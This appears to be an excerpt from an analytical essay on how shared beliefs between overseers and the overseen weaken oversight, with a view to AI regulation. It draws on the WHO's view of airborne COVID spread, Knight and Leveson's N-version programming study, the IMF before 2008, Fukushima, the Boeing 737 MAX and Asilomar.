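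The proposed cause is a belief that specialists in infection control had learnt in training, that particles larger than 5 micrometres fall quickly and only smaller ones float. Physicists knew that much larger particles can stay in the air long enough for somebody across the room to inhale them. A team that included the historian Thomas Ewing and the engineer Linsey Marr later traced the figure to research on tuberculosis, which infects people through particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. It seems that the size limit for reaching deep into the lungs was mistaken for the size limit for floating.

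No regulated industry was behind this belief, so neither bribery nor cultural capture explains it well. Ordinary incompetence doesn't either, because the WHO's advisers included some of the world's most experienced specialists in hospital infection, and they had the information once Morawska had told them. National health agencies, including the American one, were also slow to recognise airborne spread, although their officials had not sat in the advisory panel's meetings. Common training explains that better than groupthink on the panel does, though groupthink may have contributed.

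There are other explanations, though. High-grade masks were scarce in spring 2020, and calling the virus airborne would have implied that hospitals needed millions more of them. That could have made officials cautious at first, but it explains less of the delay in 2021, when supplies had improved. The evidence was also less clear than it now seems. COVID-19 spread less readily than measles, the textbook airborne disease, and many hospital workers stayed well in ordinary surgical masks. Somebody who reserved the word "airborne" for diseases like measles could reasonably have hesitated to use it for COVID-19.

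The same training did not mislead everyone about airborne spread. Hitoshi Oshitani, a virologist who had worked for the WHO, helped lead Japan's response. His team studied where clusters of cases had started, and by March 2020 the government was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation. So a medical background made the mistake more likely but not inevitable, and what the experts chose to study also mattered. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. Two years later, after consulting physicists and engineers as well as doctors, the WHO published new terminology that dropped the 5-micrometre line between droplets and aerosols.

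### How much protection a shared error removes

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 hazards. Its developer misses 10% of them, and a regulator that checks the same system also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the regulator misses 10 of the 100 hazards the developer missed, so 1% of all hazards go undetected. If they share a blind spot, the regulator might miss 60 of those 100, so 6% go undetected.

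| Regulator's errors | Misses among the 100 the developer missed | Misses among the 900 the developer found | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Correlated | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both regulators miss 100 of the 1,000 hazards, so each is 90% accurate, but the correlated regulator misses six times as many of the hazards that the developer also missed. It could still score higher on an ordinary competence test, because test designers can include only hazards that somebody already knows about. If those are the 900 that the developer found, the correlated regulator catches 96% of them and the independent one catches 90%, so a government that chose by test score would hire the regulator that gives it less protection.

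An independent judge can therefore be more useful even if much less skilled. One who misses half of all hazards, including half of the 10% the developer missed, lets only 5% through. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which a weaker judge may raise more often. It also assumes that the judge's misses are independent of the developer's, but some hazards are so hard to see that a beginner and an expert will both miss them.

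Adding more experts helps less than one might expect. Suppose n equally reliable experts each estimate a risk, and the errors in their estimates have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter around zero. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, the variance becomes

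σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Setting this equal to the variance for a number of independent experts gives the effective number:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent experts (100/30.7). Hiring another thousand barely changes the result, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 3.6, which is better than any number of experts at 0.3. The formula applies to averages of estimates. Majority votes need a different calculation, but shared errors weaken them too.

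The correlation ρ is hard to measure. Doing so requires many cases in which several judges assessed the same thing and the right answer later became known. No such records exist for rare disasters, so any figure for the correlation among AI experts, such as 0.3, is a guess.

### Twenty-seven programs that should have failed separately

Software engineers have measured shared errors more precisely. Some safety systems run several versions of the same program, each written by a different team, and use the majority answer. Such a system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986.

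Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

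Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs.

The programmers had made the same mistakes without consulting each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems,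 who had worked at Oak Ridge and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If something similar happens in a regulator, ordinary internal review would correct individual slips but leave the errors that reviewers and authors share.

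The experiment involved one fairly small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. It shows that voting is less reliable than independence would predict, not that voting is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures. That is a reason to doubt that people with the same training will make different mistakes just because they have different employers.

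AI coding agents have the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from five vendors in place of students, writing programs in three languages. Shape of Code reports that at least two Rust programs failed together on 424 inputs, compared with 6 expected if failures were independent, and that the other two languages showed a similar gap. Voting still improved reliability on average, but a regulator that asks models from several companies to check each other shouldn't count each answer as an independent opinion.

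### What shared beliefs make possible

The political scientist Peter Haas took a much kinder view of experts who think alike. In 1992 he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, ways of testing knowledge and a policy goal. He argued that when governments don't understand a problem, such a network can give them a common account of it, and so something to negotiate about. The same 1992 collection included Emanuel Adler's study of the strategists behind arms control.

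Haas's best-known example is the Mediterranean. In 1975 Israel, several Arab states, Greece and Turkey were among the governments that adopted a joint plan against pollution. At first many of them worried mainly about oil from ships. Haas credits ecologists in the United Nations and in national ministries with persuading them to deal with pollution from rivers and factories too, which they agreed to do in 1980. The United Nations also paid for laboratories and equipment, which gave poorer countries another reason to join, so the scientists' ideas were not the only cause. Still, governments that distrusted each other accepted the same account of where the pollution came from, which would have been harder if their experts had belonged to different schools of thought.

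Shared beliefs therefore speed up agreement but reduce the number of independent judgments. Haas's definition separates beliefs about causes from ways of testing them, which suggests a partial solution. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from rival American and Soviet weapons programmes accepted the same measurements of an explosion without needing to share their governments' suspicions. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise employ experts who disagree about which hazards are serious, as long as those experts accept the same test results.

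But standards of evidence can also hide hazards. Many doctors wanted clinical trials before they would change their advice on COVID-19, while physicists accepted measurements of particles and reconstructions of outbreaks. If everyone had accepted the doctors' standard, they would have agreed sooner that the case for airborne spread was weak.

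## What happened when watchdogs believed what the watched believed?

Official inquiries have partly blamed shared beliefs for the International Monetary Fund's silence before the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In all three cases, someone had produced a warning in time. But the overseers also had other reasons to keep quiet, and Boeing hid evidence from its regulator, so working out how much the shared beliefs contributed takes some effort.

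### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble, but it also monitors the world economy to warn its members of danger. Its economists regularly visit each country, and twice a year it publishes one report on world growth and another on financial stability. Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) evaluated this monitoring for the years 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* and found few clear warnings. In April 2004, the IMF called the outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade. Its managers still considered the outlook very favourable in August 2007, when American mortgage companies were already failing.

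IMF economists mostly believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble, and that crises started in poorer countries. They also thought securitisation, which bundles loans together and sells shares in them to investors, had spread the risk of bad mortgages widely enough to make it harmless. The US Federal Reserve, the British authorities and much of the economics profession believed the same. The IMF praised the United States' light regulation and advised other rich countries to copy it.

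The IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, gave one of the clearest warnings. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made the system more fragile, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to each other. The IMF put his speech on its website, but his argument did not change its research plans or its next reports. The most common explanation the evaluators later heard was that staff had thought such a crisis very unlikely. Some people said other departments resented Rajan's move into their territory.

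Others at the IMF shared Rajan's doubts. In spring 2005, one of its directors said that staff were describing the calm before the storm. Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 stability report were unconvinced by its conclusion that innovation was making banks more resilient, and so were the managers. A team of the IMF's financial experts sketched how a systemic crisis might unfold, but nobody followed it up. Since many people at the IMF had doubts, and some wrote them down, this was not a pure blind spot, in which nobody thinks of the hazard. But the doubts did not reach the headlines that governments read.

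The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, intellectual capture and weak incentives to disagree. Several senior employees told it that strong dissent could ruin a career, while nobody suffered for a conventional forecast that turned out wrong. Under those incentives, an economist does better by siding with the majority even when it is probably mistaken. Staff were also sometimes in awe of the big central banks, which had more data and many highly qualified economists.

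Two staff surveys support this account. In October 2009 an IMF department whose countries had suffered badly in the crisis surveyed its staff. Just under half of its economists agreed that others listened to their ideas, and fewer than a third thought the department had a real voice when the IMF reviewed its main reports. One respondent wrote that the IMF had praised a large country's policies for years and "now we have egg on our face". The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Survey Evidence* covers the whole organisation. In early 2010, 774 of 1,279 economists replied, and a majority said their research frequently had to agree with the IMF's views. Among officials in member countries, 45% disagreed that IMF research allowed for other perspectives. But everyone who answered already knew about the crisis, and after a failure employees have a reason to say their bosses didn't listen.

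The evaluators also asked ten outside advisers, many of them former central bankers, to comment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010) records their view that the IMF's agreement with rich countries' authorities looked like complete intellectual capture, which they partly blamed on the similar training of its economists. They accepted that there was no evidence of direct American pressure to change what the IMF wrote about the United States. One of the advisers was William White, whom officials often named as having foreseen the crisis. His judgement had proved good, but he was not neutral on whether the IMF should have listened to people like him.

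Latvia is better evidence than the interviews, because it shows how the IMF handled a similar hazard elsewhere. In a background paper for the evaluation, Nancy Wagner (2010) describes how IMF staff reporting on Latvia grew steadily more alarmed from 2004 about its credit boom, property bubble and fragile banks. In early 2007 five departments formed a joint group to follow the country. Meanwhile the teams covering the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain missed many of the same problems. So training in macroeconomics had not stopped IMF staff from recognising a dangerous boom. They were less inclined to look for one in a rich country, and less willing to annoy its government if they found one. But the warning did Latvia little good. Its dispute with the IMF over its exchange rate held up the 2007 report, and its economy shrank by 18% in 2009.

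IMF staff (2011) accepted that they had failed to warn, but disputed the evaluators' account of why. They said that "groupthink" was as much a description as an explanation, since they had weighed dissenting views against a much larger body of mainstream evidence and misjudged them. They also pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a good objection to the idea that hiring people with different backgrounds would have been enough, but it doesn't excuse the IMF's habit of playing down the doubts it already had.

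The two sides also disagreed about data. Staff said they had lacked information about the risks that banks kept off their balance sheets, and that national supervisors had refused to share it. But Nancy Wagner had already pointed out in her background paper that the IMF had praised securitisation despite missing data and uncertainty about who held the risk. Staff had required stronger evidence to deliver bad news than to accept good news. This asymmetry is perhaps the evaluation's most useful finding, because an outsider can look for it before a disaster.

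The evaluators admitted that their ranking of the causes was subjective and made with hindsight. Hindsight matters because the IMF gave one prominent warning in these years, that investors might abandon the dollar, and investors instead rushed to buy dollars in the crisis. An organisation that publicised every internal worry would issue many such mistaken warnings, and governments would learn to ignore them.

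The evaluators also could not show that a clear warning would have changed anything. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, stressed American power in a column for VoxEU. The United States had repeatedly turned down the IMF's request to examine its financial sector. Britain did agree to such an examination in 2006, but the IMF found nothing alarming. When the IMF estimated in April 2008 that losses might reach a trillion dollars, senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.

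### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water knocked out almost all the backup generators, three reactors melted down, and some 150,000 people left their homes.

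Japan's parliament set up a commission of ten people from outside the government and TEPCO. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator had amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it knew less about the plants than the companies did.

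Japanese power companies and nuclear officials both believed that a severe accident, in which reactor fuel melts, would not happen in Japan. This belief is known there as the "safety myth". They had told towns near the plants that the plants were completely safe, which made later improvements awkward, because a new safety measure implied that the plant had not been safe without it. Residents suing to close a plant could use that admission in court. In 1992 the government therefore left companies to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. Under its design guidelines, engineers also did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that somebody would soon repair the lines or the generators. Records released in 2012 showed that a government working group had asked power companies to help write the justification for keeping that guideline unchanged.

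TEPCO had several warnings about tsunamis. In 2002 a government research body said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, and put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20%. TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 and calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. The company's executives doubted the forecast, asked a civil engineering society to study the method, and put off building any defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

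Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland. In June 2009 one of them, Yukinobu Okamura, asked at a meeting of the regulator's expert panel why TEPCO had not taken that tsunami into account. Officials let the company deal with the question later. The commission found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. The regulator had also learnt of American measures for cooling a reactor after a terrorist attack destroyed its power supply, but did not pass them on to the companies.

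TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, so it did not have a blind spot about large waves. By 2008 the safety myth was probably less a conviction than a position that would have been expensive to give up, so Fukushima is a weaker example of shared belief than the phrase suggests. But the executives may honestly have thought the forecast unreliable. Japanese judges who examined the same evidence disagreed about this. One court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen in 2022, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it thought they could not have foreseen the disaster. Criminal courts acquitted the executives who stood trial.

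The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader explanation in the English edition of the report, writing that the accident was "made in Japan", the product of a culture of obedience and reluctance to question authority. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* took the main message to be that the culture was responsible rather than any single organisation. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture excuses the people who made the decisions. The Onagawa nuclear plant's survival supports his objection. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and had the same regulator, but it survived because a different company had built it on ground more than 14 metres above the sea. A senior engineer there, Yanosuke Hirai, had argued for the extra height with the tsunami of 869 in mind.

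The International House of Japan (2026) points out that several other bodies investigated Fukushima and that each drew its own lessons. The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged a reactor's safety equipment before the tsunami arrived, while later official studies blamed the tsunami instead. One of the commission's members, the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, had been warning since 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster, so this inquiry too included someone the disaster had vindicated.

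A firmer regulator might not have prevented the Fukushima accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, because a sea wall based on the 2002 forecast would probably not have stopped such a large tsunami. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could have required watertight rooms for the electrical equipment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose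 down.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that a crew facing such a fault would notice the unwanted movement within seconds, recognise it as a kind of failure they had trained for, pull back on the controls and switch off the motor in the tail. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted such assumptions, and its guidance did not explain how a manufacturer should allow for several alarms at once.

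The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft, examined the assumption in September 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail without warning, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause this in a real aircraft. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off false warnings about speed and altitude. The crews who died faced all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had expected. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with every alarm included, manufacturers of other airliners to do the same for theirs, and the FAA to work with specialists in human behaviour on better ways to check designers' assumptions about pilots.

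Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a shared blind spot. The assumption seemed reasonable, engineers on both sides had used similar ones for years, and Boeing's test could not expose the mistake because it left out the distractions that slowed pilots down. But Boeing had a strong commercial reason not to look harder. Airlines wanted an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

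A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee described what Boeing had concealed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. The FAA delegates some of its checks to Boeing employees, and four of those employees knew about the test but did not report it. In 2013, Boeing staff also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, partly to avoid closer scrutiny. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

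In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA unit responsible for training requirements by not telling it that MCAS could now operate at low speeds. According to the settlement, other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about this change. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The House investigators could not establish what the FAA would have done with the ten-second result, because Boeing hid it. If the FAA's engineers had seen the result and changed nothing, that would have been good evidence of a blind spot.

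The FAA's response to the first crash is more revealing, because by then it knew about MCAS and the accident had contradicted the assumption. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA relied on pilots again. It reminded them of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected within months. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

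No Republican on the committee endorsed the House report, although members of both parties later supported a law that tightened certification. The report also focuses on Boeing and the FAA, while Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and crew errors.

### Why three failures can't show how common failure is

All three cases are in this section because they ended badly. They can show how a belief shared by a watchdog and its industry contributes to a disaster, but not how often it does, because nobody holds an inquiry when the shared belief turns out to be right.

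Suppose 25 of 500 overseers preside over a disaster, and inquiries find that 20 of the 25 had shared the industry's belief about the hazard. That finding alone doesn't show whether the belief made failure more likely, because the answer also depends on how many of the other 475 overseers shared it. If 400 of the 500 held the belief, 20 of those 400 failed, as did 5 of the 100 who didn't hold it. Both rates are 5%, so the belief made no difference. If only 100 held it, the rates are 20% and 1.25%, and overseers who shared the belief failed sixteen times as often.

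The FAA shows why the missing cases matter. For decades it delegated work to manufacturers' employees and shared many of their assumptions, and over that time flying became very safe. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline. Close ties between a regulator and an industry evidently don't prevent good results, at least where thousands of flights a day reveal faults before they become disasters. The FAA's record is weaker evidence about hazards like a banking collapse or a tsunami, because overseers get very few chances to learn from their mistakes.

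Investigators also find it easier to spot a mistaken belief once they know how things turned out. They search the files for warnings that came true but seldom count the equally confident warnings that didn't.

Comparisons within a case avoid some of these problems. The IMF worked on Latvia and Ireland in the same years, and the same Japanese regulator approved both the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which flooded, and the Onagawa plant, which stayed dry. Because the regulator added so little to the companies' own judgments, each town's safety depended on what one company's engineers happened to think about tsunamis.

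### When researchers wrote rules for themselves

The most famous case on the other side is a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Biologists had just learnt to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments, and researchers largely complied. About 140 people then met at Asilomar to decide how to resume. Nearly all were scientists, and many wanted to do the work they were discussing.

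The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the participants postponed a few. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding rules for the scientists it funded.

Supporters of the Asilomar conference say it showed that experts can restrain themselves before anybody is hurt. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident, and he thought that their openness had won the public's trust. A sceptic who expects insiders to overlook the dangers of their own work has to explain why the participants took the hazard seriously, even though they shared the same training and profession and stood to lose from strict rules.

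But the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the rules worked. Later experiments suggested that most of the research had never been very dangerous, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had complained at the time that the precautions were excessive. If he was right, the biologists at Asilomar did share an error, but it was an exaggerated fear that delayed their work somewhat. Asilomar is also famous because it ended well, so, like the three disasters, it is a case selected by its outcome.

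Other critics object that the organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Susan Wright argued that this turned a broad public question into a technical one that biologists could settle among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private.

A panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon provided a rough check on the biologists' judgement. Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory there in 1976, and the city council suspended the riskier work while the panel reviewed it. None of the panel's members worked in the field, and they questioned experts on both sides for several months. They let the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards. On laboratory safety, people with quite different backgrounds reached nearly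 the same answer as the biologists.

The panel did not examine weapons either, because it had been asked about a laboratory in the middle of a city. Soviet scientists had attended the Asilomar conference, and Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, later used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Rules written at Asilomar could hardly have stopped a government that was already breaking a treaty. But the participants had concentrated on accidents in careful laboratories and left the question of deliberate harm to others.

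## Does changing the staff change what an institution decides?

Economists and political scientists have measured how much individual officials matter by comparing what different people decide in similar cases. These studies include ordinary decisions, whereas inquiries begin after a disaster. Several find that a different official would have made a noticeably different decision, usually within limits set by the institution or its most powerful members. Because blind spots are a matter of belief, the most relevant studies are those that show a belief caused the difference, and there are fewer of these.

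### Does it matter which economist the IMF sends?

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so if one judge's sentences are consistently longer, the judge is probably the reason. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) applied the same reasoning to the IMF. A country that borrows from the IMF has to promise economic reforms, known as conditions. An economist called a mission chief leads the small team that negotiates and drafts them. Member governments approve the conditions through the IMF's Executive Board but rarely redraft them. Most mission chiefs move on after two or three years, and many serve in several countries.

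The researchers traced the careers of 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016. One of them served in Jamaica, then Chile, then Argentina. The researchers first judged how strict this person was by checking whether Jamaica and Chile had received more conditions than expected given the country, the year and the state of the economy. They then checked whether Argentina had too. If they had included Argentina in the first step, its own economic troubles could have made its mission chief look strict.

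Mission chiefs' strictness carried over from one country to the next. Those who had been one standard deviation stricter than average elsewhere (about one in six is at least this strict) attached 6–7% more conditions, or about two extra in a typical programme of just over thirty. Lang and colleagues also read 15,790 conditions to identify their policy direction. Mission chiefs whose preference for tax rises was one standard deviation above average attached about 13% more tax-raising conditions, and those who favoured free markets attached about 5% more market-oriented ones. The choice of mission chief made no measurable difference to limits on public spending, or to conditions on debt and finance, which most programmes include in a fairly standard form.

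Haiti's 2006 programme began without any market-oriented conditions. A new mission chief arrived in 2007 and added five, on privatising the port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a state bank. The next chief kept only one in 2008 and none in 2009. Lang and colleagues chose this example because it fits their argument, so it illustrates the statistics but adds little to them.

The IMF does not assign mission chiefs at random. The researchers found that a country's economic and political circumstances did not predict how strict its next mission chief would be, but managers may know things about a country that are not in the data, and they may keep sending the same people to the hardest cases. The study also infers ideology from behaviour, and an economist who attaches many conditions may have strong faith in markets or may just be thorough.

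Education provides a partial check on this. Economists sometimes call universities near the American coasts, such as Harvard, "saltwater" and those near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago, "freshwater". Saltwater universities taught a larger role for government than freshwater ones did. Their graduates attached roughly 13% fewer spending limits and 10% fewer market-oriented conditions than graduates of universities in neither group. Freshwater graduates did not differ significantly from that comparison group, although the article's introduction says that training at free-market departments made mission chiefs more likely to demand cuts and liberalisation. People also choose universities partly because of what they already believe.

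Lang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that years inside the IMF had changed mission chiefs' habits. If beliefs formed before the job last for years even in an organisation as hierarchical as the IMF, a regulator that recruits from AI companies should not count on its own culture to replace what recruits learnt at those companies.

### Easier terms for people who think alike

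An institution's decisions also depend on who it negotiates with. In *Playing Favorites*, Nelson (2014) collected the terms of 486 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2000 and the biographies of more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries. He used the biographies to estimate how many of each borrower's top officials shared the IMF's outlook, which he described as neoliberal, meaning broadly in favour of free markets and limited government. Countries with more of these officials received better terms, measured by the number of conditions, the size of the loans, and waivers, which let a country go on drawing money after it has missed a binding condition.

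Waivers are the closest parallel to regulation here, because an overseer is deciding whether to forgive a broken promise. Nelson's result suggests that overseers forgive more readily when they share the other side's beliefs. That could be good judgement, since a finance minister who believes in a reform is more likely to carry it out, and the IMF may therefore need fewer written promises. A government that has already decided to reform may also appoint such a minister for that reason, and its decision would then explain both the appointment and the easy terms.

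Nelson assumed that the IMF's beliefs stayed the same throughout the period, so his study shows what happens when the borrower's officials change. We can only guess what would have happened if the IMF had hired different economists.

### How climate change got into the IMF's reports

No IMF working paper from the 1990s mentioned climate change. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of countries whose regular IMF economic report discussed it grew almost fivefold. In *Climate Cascades*, Clark and Zucker argue that staff caused part of this change themselves, after seeing storms and droughts damage the economies they worked on.

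One study followed 73 IMF officials, mostly resident representatives, who live in a country for about two years and help with its report. IMF managers can choose whom to send to a vulnerable country but can't know when a storm will hit it, so the timing of disasters is a little like a random experiment. For roughly every eight additional disasters an official had experienced in a posting, the probability that they had begun to discuss climate rose by three to four percentage points.

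The effect was larger when these officials moved. If a country received a representative who had discussed climate change in an earlier posting, its report became 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to mention the subject. Only 16% of reports mentioned it between 2010 and 2018, so this nearly doubled the usual rate. The calculation compares reports on the same country in different years, so a country's permanent exposure to storms cannot explain the result. The result also held when Clark and Zucker accounted for who was running the IMF, which was important to check because Christine Lagarde, its head from 2011 to 2019, promoted the subject herself.

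However, the disaster test included only officials who mentioned climate change at some point, so it shows when they started but not how many others lived through disasters without changing their reports. Mission chiefs often take the lead in drafting, so the representative's influence is partly an assumption. Mentioning climate change is also much easier than making a decision about it. Each additional mention came with about 300 more words in the report, which suggests that staff added climate change to their usual subjects without dropping any.

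Even so, this study comes closest to measuring a blind spot. Nearly everyone in an organisation had left out a hazard, and some began to include it after working where it did visible damage. They did not need a new employer or a different degree, but they did need to be there in person, much as Matthew Meselson needed to go to Sverdlovsk.

### When powerful governments step in

Many political scientists have long argued that powerful states decide what international organisations do, and that staff have only a marginal influence. Copelovitch (2008) reported that recent work had identified two main political influences on IMF lending: American economic and geopolitical interests, and IMF bureaucrats' efforts to benefit themselves. The staff's beliefs play little part in either explanation.

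The political scientist Randall Stone's compromise is that governments usually leave staff alone, because constant interference would ruin the organisation's reputation for fairness, but take temporary control when something they care about is at stake. Kennard and Stanescu (2020), in *Do International Bureaucrats Matter?*, similarly argue that individuals have an independent influence where an institution's rules make it credible that governments won't interfere.

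Lang and colleagues tested Stone's idea by splitting IMF programmes in half according to how often the borrower voted with the United States at the United Nations. A mission chief's strictness elsewhere predicted about 11.5% more conditions among borrowers that voted with the United States less often, and about 6.4% more among the rest. The second figure was not statistically significant, so they concluded that staff biases matter only where powerful members have little interest.

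That conclusion is stronger than the numbers. The gap between the two estimates is 5.1 points. Their standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are 3.6 and 4.0 points, so if we treat the halves as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(3.6² + 4.0²) ≈ 5.4.

The gap is smaller than its standard error. Staff may well have less influence over loans to American allies, but the data are also consistent with their having the same influence everywhere.

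Leaders seem to matter as well. Copelovitch and Rickard (2021) found in *Partisan technocrats* that the IMF demanded less liberalisation of labour markets when its managing director was left of centre. But member governments choose the managing director, so a change of director may partly reflect a change in what those governments want.

Work on climate change later showed the limits of governments' tolerance. Clark and Zucker thought that IMF staff had gained freedom to act because the fund's largest members disagreed about climate change, and because governments may care less about economic reports than about loan terms. In autumn 2025, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, demanded that the World Bank drop some of its climate finance targets and also finance gas, oil and coal, according to Mother Jones' *Don't Mention Climate* (2026). Senior staff at several international institutions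 said the United States, which holds about 17% of the bank's capital, had put pressure on the IMF too, although climate was still on the agenda. Staff who have learnt to see a hazard can therefore find that their institution's largest shareholder would rather they didn't write about it.

### Favours for a future employer, or a display of skill?

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Economists have two main hypotheses about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials who still work for the regulator. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The human capital hypothesis is that officials work harder to show that they understand the rules and can handle difficult cases, because companies want to hire people with those skills.

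| | Favours | Display of skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer pays for | Goodwill and contacts | Expertise |
| Decisions before the official leaves | More lenient, especially towards likely employers | Tougher or more thorough |
| When the industry is hiring | Leniency increases | Effort increases |
| Likely effect of banning later industry jobs | Less reason to be lenient | Less reason to work hard, and fewer good recruits |

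Both hypotheses can be true of the same person, who might be tough on most companies but spare the one they hope to join.

The best evidence of favours comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied just over a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether to grant a patent, and many leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. The office allocates applications within each specialist unit almost at random. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but mostly do so with little scrutiny.

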